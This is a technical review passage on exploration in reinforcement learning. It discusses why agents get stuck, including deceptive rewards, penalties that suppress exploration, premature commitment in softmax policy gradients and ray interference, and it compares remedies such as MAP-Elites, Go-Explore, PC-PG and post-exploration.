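In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine with a limited air supply. Agents trained on reward alone dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air, because surfacing means giving up points for a while. Agents trained on novelty alone learned to surface in all five runs. The adaptive mix of reward and novelty stayed stuck because it adjusted the weighting w only every 50 generations. When Conti and colleagues adjusted it every ten, the adaptive mix did as well as the equal mix.

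They had seen ES get stuck early on five of the twelve games, and the equal mix scored higher than reward alone on all five. It scored lower on six of the other seven, and every version scored 0 on the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge. Novelty therefore helped where the reward was deceptive and usually lowered the score elsewhere. It did not help with the sparse rewards of Montezuma's Revenge, even though the behaviour description included the game's entire memory at every step.

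DQN's score on Seaquest counts against the view that the reward alone is at fault. DQN had no novelty bonus, yet it scored over four times as much as ES trained on reward alone. An earlier group that trained ES with different settings also avoided this trap. Since the same reward can trap one learner and not another, the learning rule is part of the explanation.

### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

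Novelty search ignores the reward even where it is informative. Quality-diversity algorithms use the reward, but only to compare candidates of the same kind. Mouret and Clune borrow an example from Lehman and Stanley, in which selecting all organisms by speed would eliminate butterflies and bacteria, but selecting the fastest of each type would preserve every type.

MAP-Elites is a simple version of this. The programmer chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The algorithm then runs as follows:

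1. It creates some random candidates, measures their features and performance, and puts each one in the matching cell. If several belong to the same cell, only the best stays.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches its features, which may be a different one.
4. If that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.
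5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used up its budget.

Suppose the fastest short robot found so far runs at 5 metres per second and the fastest tall one at 2. A search for speed alone would soon drop the tall robot. MAP-Elites keeps it and is as likely to alter it as any other robot it has kept. If tall robots could eventually reach 8 metres per second, the slow one is a stepping stone to those faster designs. Altering a slow tall robot can also produce a fast short one, because MAP-Elites files each altered copy under the copy's own height.

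Mouret and Clune tested this on networks that take eight pixels as input and have to detect whether there is an object on both the left and the right. MAP-Elites sorted the networks into a grid by their connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. In 20 runs, it found better-performing networks than even an algorithm that selected for performance alone. The researchers think this is because the problem is deceptive. They also traced the ancestry of four of the best networks and found that their lineages often crossed several distant regions of the grid. This fits the idea of stepping stones, but four lineages are a small sample, and the researchers described their data as preliminary.

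Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs a great many trials to search every cell. They propose a way to reduce that number, based on the observation that the best solutions in different cells tend to have much in common.

A separate mechanism for diversity may not be necessary. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the reward into several parts, for instance one for each quarter of a maze, and uses lexicase selection, which considers the parts one at a time in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on each. With 16 or 64 parts, this method outperformed MAP-Elites in the maze. The result suggests that some of the harm comes from adding the parts into a single score. But splitting the reward by location also protects candidates that do well in unusual places, much as a grid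 of cells does, so the programmer still has to decide which differences matter.

### Penalties and small rewards

In Pitfall, small penalties stop exploration almost completely. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, standard agents learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start. The group expects the same problem outside games. For example, someone who sends a robot to find survivors in a disaster area might sensibly tell it to avoid getting damaged. But at first, exploring is much more likely to damage the robot than to find anyone, so the robot may learn not to explore.

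Pitfall's rewards are also extremely sparse, so the game can't show how much of the failure is due to the penalties. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) separated the two causes in a small game called MysteryPath. The agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same for an episode of up to 128 steps and then changes, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember it. Reaching the goal earns 1 point.

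In the penalty version, each fall also subtracts 1/128 of a point. The researchers describe the best strategy as unchanged, because falls are avoidable. This is strictly true only for an agent that knows the path, since one that has to find it will sometimes fall. But the penalty is so small that an agent that falls 14 times and then reaches the goal still earns about 0.89 points.

They trained six types of network, five with some form of memory and one without, for 20 million steps. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over ten runs. E3B and NovelD are novelty bonuses. E3B rewards observations unlike those seen earlier in the episode, and NovelD is the later form of BeBold.

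| Network | Goal reward only | With penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With the penalty and no bonus, agents stopped falling, but they stayed on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out and never reached the goal during training. Their policies remained highly random because every move between safe tiles was worth the same, so a researcher who monitored only policy entropy would have missed the problem. Malegaonkar and colleagues call the result "a sampling failure rather than premature convergence" because they reserve the second term for policies that have lost their randomness. These agents did converge prematurely in the broader sense of settling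 on an inferior behaviour before trying better ones enough.

With either bonus, NovelD or E3B, agents with memory started exploring again and first reached the goal within a few thousand steps. The bonus did not have to outweigh the penalty. NovelD's bonus was only about 0.3 times the penalty per step, but with GatedDeltaNet it worked about as well as E3B's, which was 2.6 times the penalty. One possible reason is that a step onto the path earns the bonus without the penalty and leads to more new tiles.

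A small reward for returning to known tiles, used in place of the penalty, did almost as much harm. Each return earned less than a thousandth of a point, and an agent could collect at most 0.1 points per episode this way, a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. Even so, success without a bonus fell to 7% or less for every network.

However, a similar penalty on movement caused no such collapse in a second game, where the agent has to remember an object and choose the matching one at a junction. The researchers attribute this to the game having no place to wait without a penalty, but they also describe one of its actions as penalty-free. A more likely reason is that guessing at the junction succeeds half the time, so agents find the reward early. If so, a penalty does the most damage when agents learn to stay still before they have found a reward that outweighs it.

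Adding random noise to rewards may free a stuck agent without a novelty bonus. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add noise to every reward and gradually reduce it during training. The noise averages zero, so it favours no state in the long run, but it keeps pushing the policy in new directions. They argue that almost every state is new early in training, so random rewards can work about as well as a novelty bonus. In their experiments with simulated robots, the noise improved PPO and helped agents escape inferior strategies on several tasks.

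Positive rewards can also trap agents that do explore. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained groups of agents to travel to a series of goals on a crowded grid. The original reward was 0.01 for each step onto the planned route, given every 20 steps. Their method learned a more frequent reward from this one. With 16 agents, it raised the total original reward by 78%, but the agents reached only about one goal every two episodes. They had learned to step back and forth, which earned the small reward about half the time, although continuing along the route would have earned it more often. Abboud and Gal think that agents blocked one another early in training, and that the learned reward then reinforced the few behaviours it had data on.

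Raising PPO's exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35 helped in most cases, and the more varied behaviour was often enough to break the habit. One version with 32 agents went from two or three goals per episode to about 30, though another with eight agents barely improved. The MysteryPath agents, by contrast, were already acting at random, but only on the tiles where they could not fall.

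## The view that the learning rule commits too early

On Seaquest, DQN did far better than evolution strategies with the same reward, so the outcome can depend on how an agent learns from its reward. Theorists have studied this most closely in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. They often use a bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent picks one of a few actions, receives a reward and starts again. Nothing is far away or hidden, and no reward leads away from a better one. Yet a policy-gradient agent can settle on an inferior action for a very long time, and some versions can do so permanently.

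### Why agents barely learn a rare good action

The agent stores a number θ(a) for each action a, called its preference. The softmax formula turns preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b. If r(a) is the average reward for action a, the policy's expected reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b). Policy-gradient learning changes each preference in proportion to its effect on J. A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other probability π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up what these changes do to J gives

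∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) (r(a) − J).

The action's advantage, r(a) − J, is how much more it earns than the policy does on average. The expected push on an action's preference is therefore its probability times its advantage. In tasks with many steps, the push is also proportional to how often the agent visits the state.

Suppose the usual action gives a reward of 0.5 and a better one gives a reward of 1 but has a probability of only 0.001. The policy's average reward is 0.5005, so the better action has an advantage of 0.4995 and gets a push of about 0.0005. If the two actions were equally likely, the push would be 0.125, or about 250 times as large.

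A real agent has to estimate this push from the actions it samples. It picks the better action about once in 1,000 tries, which raises that action's preference by almost the full learning rate. In the other 999 tries it is rewarded for the usual action, and together these rewards lower the better action's preference by about half that amount.

The table shows how many updates the better action needs to reach a probability of 50%, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no sampling noise. The last column is for a supervised learner that has the same two preferences and is told the right answer at every update.

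| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 15 |
| 1% | 1,100 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 51 |

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ray Interference* that the reinforcement-learning update has an extra factor, the action's own probability, which the supervised update lacks. The factor arises because the policy being trained also chooses the data.

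### Slow learning and permanent commitment

The plain softmax gradient is slow, but in a bandit it eventually learns to choose the best action. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that with any constant learning rate, the probability of choosing that action is certain to approach 1. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, and it does not extend to tasks with many steps.

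The guarantee holds because the updates shrink as the policy concentrates on one action. Once an action has a probability near 1, rewarding it again hardly changes the policy. In the example above, even 1,000 picks of the usual action in a row would lower the better action's probability only from 0.001 to 0.0009. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that these probabilities can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the agent is certain to keep returning to every action.

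But it may take a very long time. *Small steps no more* also reports an experiment with four actions that paid 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 on average. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best action. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from it at a rate of 100, and three in ten were at a rate of 1,000. Early in training, those runs had become almost certain to choose a wrong action.

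The natural policy gradient is a popular way to speed up learning. It removes the factor π(a) by correcting for the shape of the softmax formula. When the rewards are known exactly, each update adds the learning rate times r(a) to the preference for each action a. The better action in the example then reaches 50% after about 140 updates instead of 10,000. Researchers often interpret PPO and its predecessor TRPO as versions of this method.

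A real agent sees only the reward for the action it picked. The sampled version of the natural gradient therefore raises the chosen action's preference by the learning rate times r(a)/π(a) and leaves the others unchanged. This update is correct on average, but each pick of the usual action raises its preference by about 0.05, however dominant it already is. After 100 such picks in a row, the better action's probability falls to 0.000007. Even with unlimited tries, the agent has only about a 2% chance of ever picking the better action.

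Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that such permanent commitment can happen and showed that it depends on two settings, one of which is the step size. They ran the sampled natural gradient 100 times at each of three increasing step sizes on a bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs committed to the action with reward 0.

The other setting is the baseline, a number the algorithm subtracts from each reward before the update. It doesn't change the average update, so researchers had mostly treated it as a way to reduce noise. But it determines whether an action becomes more or less likely after the agent takes it. All of these runs used a baseline of −1, so even a reward of 0 counted as a gain of 1, and the agent became more likely to repeat whatever it had just done. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour.

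Reducing the noise in updates can even make an agent more likely to commit too early. In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises noise can fall below 0.7. Choosing the second-best action then reinforces it, and the agent can get stuck on it permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives noisier updates, but every update makes the best action more likely, and the agent is certain to find it.

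Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general rule. They imagine that the agent happens to pick the same action at every step, and measure how fast the probability of all the other actions shrinks. If it shrinks faster than 1/t for some inferior action, measured as a power of t, the agent has a chance of never leaving that action. Their comparison of the two methods shows that the faster one with exact gradients is the unsafe one with samples:

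| Learning rule | Exact gradients | Sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax gradient | finds the best action; error shrinks like 1/t | finds the best action eventually |
| Natural gradient | finds the best action; error shrinks exponentially | can commit to a wrong action for good |

Mei and colleagues prove that an agent with no outside information about which action is best can't, in general, converge faster than 1/t without risking that it never finds that action. The proof covers bandits with fixed, positive rewards, in which the agent learns only from the actions its current policy chooses.

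They think this explains why the same algorithm can succeed with one random seed and fail with another, and why it helps to train several agents and keep the best. If each run has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about one in a thousand. The proof may not fully apply to PPO, however, because PPO limits the size of each update and normally uses the policy's estimated value as its baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that such a baseline can make the sampled natural gradient converge to the best policy, at least when rewards are fixed.

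Chung and colleagues found some evidence of committal behaviour beyond bandits. They trained agents in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. They calculated the exact value of every action under the current policy, so errors in value estimates played no part. With the lowest baseline, agents settled on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines kept more varied policies and earned more reward, though they didn't fully converge to the best policy.

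### Exponential time along a chain

The plain softmax gradient can be impractically slow in tasks with many steps, even when the algorithm calculates each update from complete knowledge of the task and the agent has nothing to discover by trial and error. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* for a task they designed for the purpose. The agent has at most three actions in each state, starts with equal probabilities for all of them, and is equally likely to begin in any state.

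The main part of the task is a chain of states. In each one, the agent can stop for a reward of about 0.5 or continue towards a reward of about 1. Continuing is always best, but it yields more than stopping only if the agent also chooses correctly in later states. While the policy in those states is still poor, continuing yields less than stopping on average, so each update makes it less likely. By the time the agent has learned the later states, continuing has become so unlikely that updates barely raise its probability.

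This delay compounds from the end of the chain back to its start. Li and colleagues show that learning a state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places closer to the end. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places further back takes about 32,000, and the ones after that 5.6 million and 13 billion. For a discount factor γ above 0.96 and a large enough number of states S, the total is at least

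(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ))),

where η is the learning rate and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The researchers don't give values for the constants, so the formula shows how the time grows but can't predict it for a particular game.

The plain softmax gradient is slow here, but it still reaches the best policy in the end, and with exact gradients the natural gradient avoids the exponential delay. In a sense, the agent is right to favor stopping, because stopping is better for an agent that can't yet finish the route. A deceptive reward has the same effect, but here the deception disappears as soon as the agent masters the later steps.

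### Ray interference

Progress on one part of a task can also hold back another, because a neural network uses the same weights for both. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference, because a diagram of the learning process looks like a ray, the fish. It occurs only when improving one part worsens another through the shared weights and the data comes from the current policy.

Their simplest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is right in the first situation and action 2 in the second. Each situation has a weight of its own, and both share a third weight that favours one action over the other everywhere. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. With exact expected updates and very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

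2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. The first term is what the agent learns from its own successes in that situation, and the second is the damage from learning in the other one.

If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ falls at 0.006. J₂ begins to recover only when J₁ is nearly perfect and its influence fades. By then J₂ may be so low that the agent rarely produces the successes it needs to learn from. J₂ would improve about 80 times more slowly at 0.01 than at 0.1. The learning curve therefore rises, stays flat for a long time and rises again.

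In the two mazes, the agent forgot a route because it had stopped taking it. Here the agent gets worse at one of the two situations even though both come up equally often throughout. The effect could be stronger in a game, because an agent tends to spend more time where it already earns rewards.

Schaul and colleagues removed each condition in turn. The long flat stretches disappeared when each situation had its own network, or when the agent learned from uniformly random actions or from the right answers. With eight situations instead of two, agents usually learned the last few one at a time, and each flat stretch took exponentially longer than the one before. None of these stretches is permanent, because a direction of improvement always remains.

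They name Montezuma's Revenge as a game that may be affected, since an agent has to be competent in many different rooms, but they did not test it. The softmax formula alone can't explain the early failures there, because DQN doesn't use it and still scored 0. But DQN does share weights between rooms and learns mostly from the behavior of its recent policies, so interference may have contributed.

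### Distance, dimensions and delay

Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are sparse in two ways. Few of the things an agent can do earn anything, and those rewards come only after many steps. Vastola and Rajan (2026) call the first spatial sparsity and the second temporal sparsity. Their paper, *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separates the two in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

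In their task, an agent moves through a space of D dimensions by choosing a sequence of velocities. It earns a reward only if it ends up close to a target, minus a small cost for effort. Its policy consists of an average velocity for each time step plus random variation, which provides the exploration. In the basic version, if the agent starts out aiming well wide of the target, the time it needs to learn is approximately

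C · (2π/β)^(D/2) · exp(βd²/2) / d².

Here d is the distance between the target and the agent's average endpoint at the start of training. The target's effective width, 1/√β, combines its real size with the spread of the agent's exploration. C depends on the learning rate, the size of the reward and β.

The agent learns only from episodes that end near the target, and the chance of ending there falls steeply with the agent's starting distance. An agent that starts six target widths away takes roughly 9,000 times as long to learn as one that starts four away. If the typical starting error is one target width in each dimension, each added dimension multiplies the time by about four.

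The number of time steps M does not appear in the formula, and in simulations in one and two dimensions, dividing the journey into more steps did not slow learning. Delay had a milder effect, in that the agent first learned to reach the target by a crooked path and straightened it later, because only the small effort cost favors a straight path. Vastola and Rajan conclude that spatial sparsity, not delay, causes the exponential slowdown in their model.

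This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who blame long horizons and delayed rewards, but the steps in the two tasks depend on one another differently. Vastola and Rajan reward the sum of all movements, so a bad step loses the agent a little distance that a later step can recover. One wrong choice ends the attempt in Li and colleagues' chain, and also in the blind cliff walk, where every extra step halves the chance of success. So delay may be fairly harmless in itself, but it often comes with more decisions that all have to be right. For example, an agent that misses the jump over the skull on the way to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge can't make up for it later.

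The model also leaves out much of what makes games hard. The agent chooses all its movements in advance, and its policy is linear. Each time step has its own parameters, so ray interference between steps can't occur. The equations describe average updates, so they can't show an agent committing to a wrong action through bad luck.

Vastola and Rajan calculated how the agent should adjust its exploration to learn as fast as possible. With the best adjustment, learning time grows with the cube of the starting distance instead of exponentially, although it still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the ideal variation lies along the line between the agent's current endpoint and the target, and an agent that has never found the target can't locate that line.

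A more practical possibility emerged in a version where the target's position varied between episodes and the agent received information about it. While learning to use this information, the agent temporarily overreacted to it, which spread its endpoints over a larger area and made it hit the target more often. When the information varied enough between episodes, this overreaction also removed the exponential dependence on distance, without a hand-designed exploration schedule.

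### Remedies and their limits

Entropy bonuses are the usual protection against early commitment, and they work best before an action has become rare. The push that an entropy bonus gives to an action's preference is

−w π(a) (ln π(a) + H),

where w is the weight of the bonus and H the policy's entropy. This push also contains the factor π(a). In the example with rewards of 0.5 and 1, a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.00007 to the better action's push of 0.0005. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.0007 and more than doubles it.

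Chung and colleagues note that a heavy entropy bonus keeps the agent from becoming certain of a wrong action, but also keeps it from the best policy, which may have to be certain. With a weight of 0.1, the agent in this example would eventually choose the better action 99.3% of the time, but with a weight of 0.5, only 73%. The right weight therefore depends on the size of the rewards. A policy can also stay random without exploring, as the MysteryPath agents did on their safe tiles. Loss of entropy is a concern in training language models too.

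Another option is to replace the softmax formula. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) lists two known faults of the softmax gradient, slow convergence and sensitivity to the starting point. The escort transform, an alternative, makes each probability proportional to a power of the preference's absolute value. According to *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), this transform is theoretically guaranteed to escape quickly from a one-sided policy. But Mei and colleagues caution that researchers had established its advantages only for exact gradients, and such advantages can turn into failures with sampling, as they do for the natural gradient.

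A smaller learning rate makes commitment less likely, but the rate may have to be impractically small. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves an upper limit on regret, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. The limit holds if the learning rate is small compared with the square of the gap between the best and second-best actions. If that gap shrinks tenfold, the rate has to shrink a hundredfold, and the limit on regret grows a hundredfold. Lattimore calls this requirement "disappointing". A continuous-time companion paper, *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), cites a 2025 result that regret can grow much faster if the learning rate exceeds the gap itself.

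Agents can also choose actions using a different policy from the one they are training. Chung and colleagues prove that the sampled natural gradient converges to the best action in a bandit, whatever the baseline, if every action keeps a high enough minimum probability of being chosen and the updates correct for the difference between the two policies. The minimum may shrink over time, but more slowly than 1/√t. Epsilon-greedy exploration meets this condition, but it causes derailment in long games. Others have proved convergence for methods, such as PC-PG, that use exploration bonuses or several policies.

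Optimistic starting values are a remedy for agents that estimate the value of each action. Suppose the real rewards are 0.5 and 1. If both estimates start at 2, the agent will lower its estimate for whichever action it tries first, then switch to the other. If they start at 0, the agent might try the action with the reward of 0.5, raise that estimate to 0.5 and never try the other. Optimism is harder to maintain in a neural network, because lowering the estimate for one state also lowers the estimates for similar states the agent hasn't visited.

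In policy-gradient methods, a high baseline has much the same effect. When a reward falls short of the baseline, the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action that earned it. Chung and colleagues found that the usual baseline, the policy's own value, tends to be optimistic in this sense, which may be one reason it works well in practice. But Mei and colleagues show that if the baseline exceeds even the best reward, every action becomes less likely whenever the agent takes it, and the policy never settles on one.

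## What explains Go-Explore's gains

Go-Explore's scores are the main evidence for the view that agents fail because they don't get back to promising states they have already reached. But Go-Explore differs from an agent with a novelty bonus in several ways. It keeps an archive of states and returns to one before exploring, which is meant to prevent detachment and derailment. The best-known version also loads saved states, searches a deterministic game and, in its highest-scoring runs, uses cells that programmers designed for that game. Those advantages might help almost any algorithm, so the scores alone can't show which part of the method produced the gains.

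### The robot arm

Ecoffet and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the target shelf. The arm could move all nine of its joints over their full range, whereas roboticists often restrict an arm's movements to make a chance grasp more likely.

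The programmers defined each cell by the gripper's position in blocks half a metre wide, whether the gripper is touching the object with one finger or grasping it with both, and whether the object is on the target shelf. For shelves with doors, they also included the positions of the door and the latch. Go-Explore loaded a saved state and took 30 random actions from there, repeating its previous action 90% of the time.

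The group compared this with PPO alone and with PPO plus a count bonus. The bonus used the same cells and added 1/√n to the reward on the first visit to a cell in each episode.

| Method | Runs per shelf | Actions per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 | 1 billion | no reward in any run |
| PPO with a count bonus | 10 | 2 billion | no reward in any run |
| Go-Explore, exploration phase | 50 | 20 million | reached the target shelf in every run |

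The arm acts 12.5 times per second, so 20 million actions are about 19 days of movement and 2 billion are about five years. After a billion actions, the agent with the count bonus had still found only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore had.

The group then trained a policy on the routes from each of the 200 exploration runs. In 198 cases the policy learned to put the object on the shelf more than 98.5% of the time. Each of those runs used fewer actions than the count-bonus runs, even with both phases included.

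The bonus agent had the same cells, so good cells alone can't explain Go-Explore's success on this task. Saved states might still explain it, since only Go-Explore could load them.

### Derailment or failure to learn

To find out where the bonus agent got stuck, Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 of its runs, five per shelf. They divided the task into touching the object, grasping it and lifting it. The agent discovered grasping in all 20 runs, but in 18 of them the count for grasping was at most a tenth of the count for touching. In one of the other two runs, the agent never discovered lifting, and in the other, the count for lifting was less than a tenth of the count for grasping.

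The group considers this evidence of derailment because the agent rarely got back to the next stage of the task, even though it had already found that stage and the bonus for it was among the highest available.

The counts are consistent with derailment, but they would look much the same if the agent had never learned to grasp. Policy-gradient methods learn slowly from rare successes, and the extra incentive to grasp was modest. With a bonus of 1/√n, a count ten times lower makes the bonus only about three times as large. If an agent has touched the object in a million episodes and grasped it in 100,000, the bonus is 0.001 for touching and about 0.003 for grasping.

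The later training phase also suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. In that phase, PPO learned to grasp reliably even though it still explored by varying its actions at random. The difference was that the backward algorithm started the arm near the end of a successful route, where successes are frequent. The network also controlled how much its movements varied, so it could become more precise as it learned. Noise may have kept the bonus agent from getting the successes it needed to become precise, in which case derailment and slow learning would have reinforced each other.

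Switching off the randomness in the bonus agent's trained policy and counting how often it grasped the object could help separate these explanations. Frequent grasping would mean that noise had been disrupting a skill the agent had, while continued failure would mean that it had not learned the skill. The group reports no such test. The experiment shows that the agent had trouble getting back to grasping, but only suggests that exploratory noise was the reason.

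### PC-PG's collection of policies

An algorithm can also remember places without storing any states. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, store policies instead. Their algorithm, Policy Cover-Policy Gradient, keeps the policies it has learned so far and uses them to travel to places it already knows. It always begins at the normal start of the task, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the stored policies and record which states they visit and which actions they take there.
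2. Assign a bonus to combinations of state and action that the whole collection has rarely tried.
3. Train a new policy on task reward plus bonus, starting from places the stored policies reach.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

The third step resembles Go-Explore's return, except that an old policy guides the agent back. Later training can't erase a route, because the policy that follows it is still in the collection.

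In the version with a mathematical guarantee, the bonus is either zero or

1/(1 − γ),

which is the most an agent could ever earn if each step pays at most 1. With γ = 0.99, that is 100. A combination keeps this bonus until the stored policies have covered it well enough. In a small environment where the algorithm can count every combination separately, this simply means until the number of visits passes a threshold. Wherever a bonus is still available, the new policy picks at random among the actions that earn it.

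Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PC-PG finds a policy close to the best one. In a small environment, the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the length of the horizon and the required accuracy. Ordinary policy-gradient methods can need exponentially more samples as the horizon grows. The guarantee also covers larger environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. It does not cover neural networks, so they tested those experimentally.

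### The two-sided combination lock

Their main test closely resembles the two-maze thought experiment. The agent's first action takes it into one of two chains, each H steps long. At every step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead state it can't recover from. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, and the agent can't tell at the start which is which.

Each step to a good state carries a penalty of 1/H, while a step to a dead state carries none. The penalties for completing a chain add up to about 1, leaving a net reward of about 4 for the better chain and 1 for the other. An agent that has never reached the end of either chain learns to enter a dead state as soon as possible. Random actions complete a chain of length 15 about once in 10^15 attempts.

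The table shows how often each algorithm succeeded in 20 runs.

| Chain length | PPO | PPO with RND | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 55% | 100% |

RND's bonus outweighed the penalties, and the agent typically reached the end of one chain. Its policy then quickly became deterministic, and the agent stopped exploring the other chain. PC-PG's stored policies together covered both chains almost evenly.

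RND's success rate barely changes between lengths 5 and 15, which is evidence against derailment as the cause, because noise along the way should make longer chains harder. The rate is about half, as expected if the agent explores one chain first, more or less by chance, and never properly explores the other. But even the longest chain is short compared with the sequences needed in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps still completes 15 steps 86% of the time, so derailment was unlikely to show up in this test.

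The result fits detachment, and Agarwal and colleagues describe it as forgetting. It also fits premature convergence, because once an agent has found a reward of 2, its policy may become too deterministic to find anything better. A second experiment removes that possibility by using mazes with no task reward, so RND could not have committed to one. PC-PG still visited a clearly larger share of the locations than RND over 10 million steps.

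PC-PG also did better on MountainCar, where a car earns 100 points for reaching the top of a hill and gets a small penalty for each action. PPO learned to do nothing, RND solved the task in only some runs, and PC-PG found a good policy in all five runs.

These experiments show that an agent can keep track of several frontiers without loading saved states, but they do not isolate the effect of the memory. PC-PG calculates its bonus differently from RND, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test that bonus without the stored policies. The environments were also far smaller than Montezuma's Revenge.

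### Exploring after arrival

Go-Explore also differs from many earlier agents in what it does after reaching its target. Goal-based agents usually start a new episode or pick another target, whereas Go-Explore explores from the target it has reached. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022), in *First Go, then Post-Explore*, call this post-exploration and point out that the Go-Explore group never compared the same algorithm with and without it.

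The researchers used an agent that picked a state it had visited and followed a learned policy back to it. In one version the episode ended on arrival, and in the other the agent took some random actions after arriving, which counted towards its training budget. At the end, the researchers turned exploration off and tested how well the agent could reach any state they asked for.

Post-exploration helped in all five environments: three small grid worlds, a simulated arm that has to reach a point, and a U-shaped maze with continuous movement. In a grid world of four rooms, the agent without post-exploration had barely entered the last room after 200,000 steps, while the agent with it had explored three rooms thoroughly and started on the fourth. In the two continuous environments the advantage disappeared by the end of training, probably because the agent without post-exploration had also discovered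 everything by then.

This comparison makes post-exploration look especially valuable, because an agent that stops on arrival can discover new places only by accident on the way. An ordinary bonus agent doesn't stop when it reaches somewhere new. *When to Go, and When to Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, includes a fairer comparison in which the agent receives another target as soon as it reaches the first. Post-exploration helped less in that comparison, but it still helped, because the next target often led the agent back into familiar territory.

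The earlier version also tested the idea behind derailment by varying how often the agent acted at random while travelling. In the four rooms, rates of 0%, 10% and 30% made much less difference than post-exploration did, and only a rate of 100% removed most of the benefit. In a grid world with lava, a rate of 10% even improved performance. But the journeys were short, and a wrong step in an open room delays the agent only slightly. Derailment should matter most on long routes where mistakes are fatal, and these grid worlds contain few such routes.

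Yang and colleagues found further gains from choosing when and how long to post-explore. The agent did slightly better if it sometimes skipped post-exploration in places it had already visited many times. It also used its random actions more efficiently if it explored longer after longer journeys, instead of always exploring for a fixed number of steps, as Go-Explore does.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022), in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, removed three parts of their own variant of Go-Explore, one at a time, in a continuous maze. Without exploration after arrival, the agent covered much less of the maze. Removing either its preference for rarely visited areas or the intermediate targets on the way also hurt. The agent never loaded a saved state, so each part has some value without resets.

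### The dispute over saved states

The objection to using saved states is that they change the task. A bonus agent has to learn a route before it can use it, and it may fail along the way on every attempt. Go-Explore's best-known version avoids both problems by restoring saved states. It also searches a deterministic game, where an action that worked once from a saved state will always work again. Real environments are rarely deterministic and rarely let an agent restore a saved state. A physical robot, for example, can't return to an exact earlier state on command.

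Ecoffet and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning usually takes place in simulators, because it needs so many attempts and trial and error with real machines can be dangerous. A modern simulator should be able to save and load its state, so they see no reason to ignore that ability. Engineers already train robots in simulation before moving the policies to real machines. The final Atari policies play under sticky actions and never load a saved state, so the advantage exists only during training.

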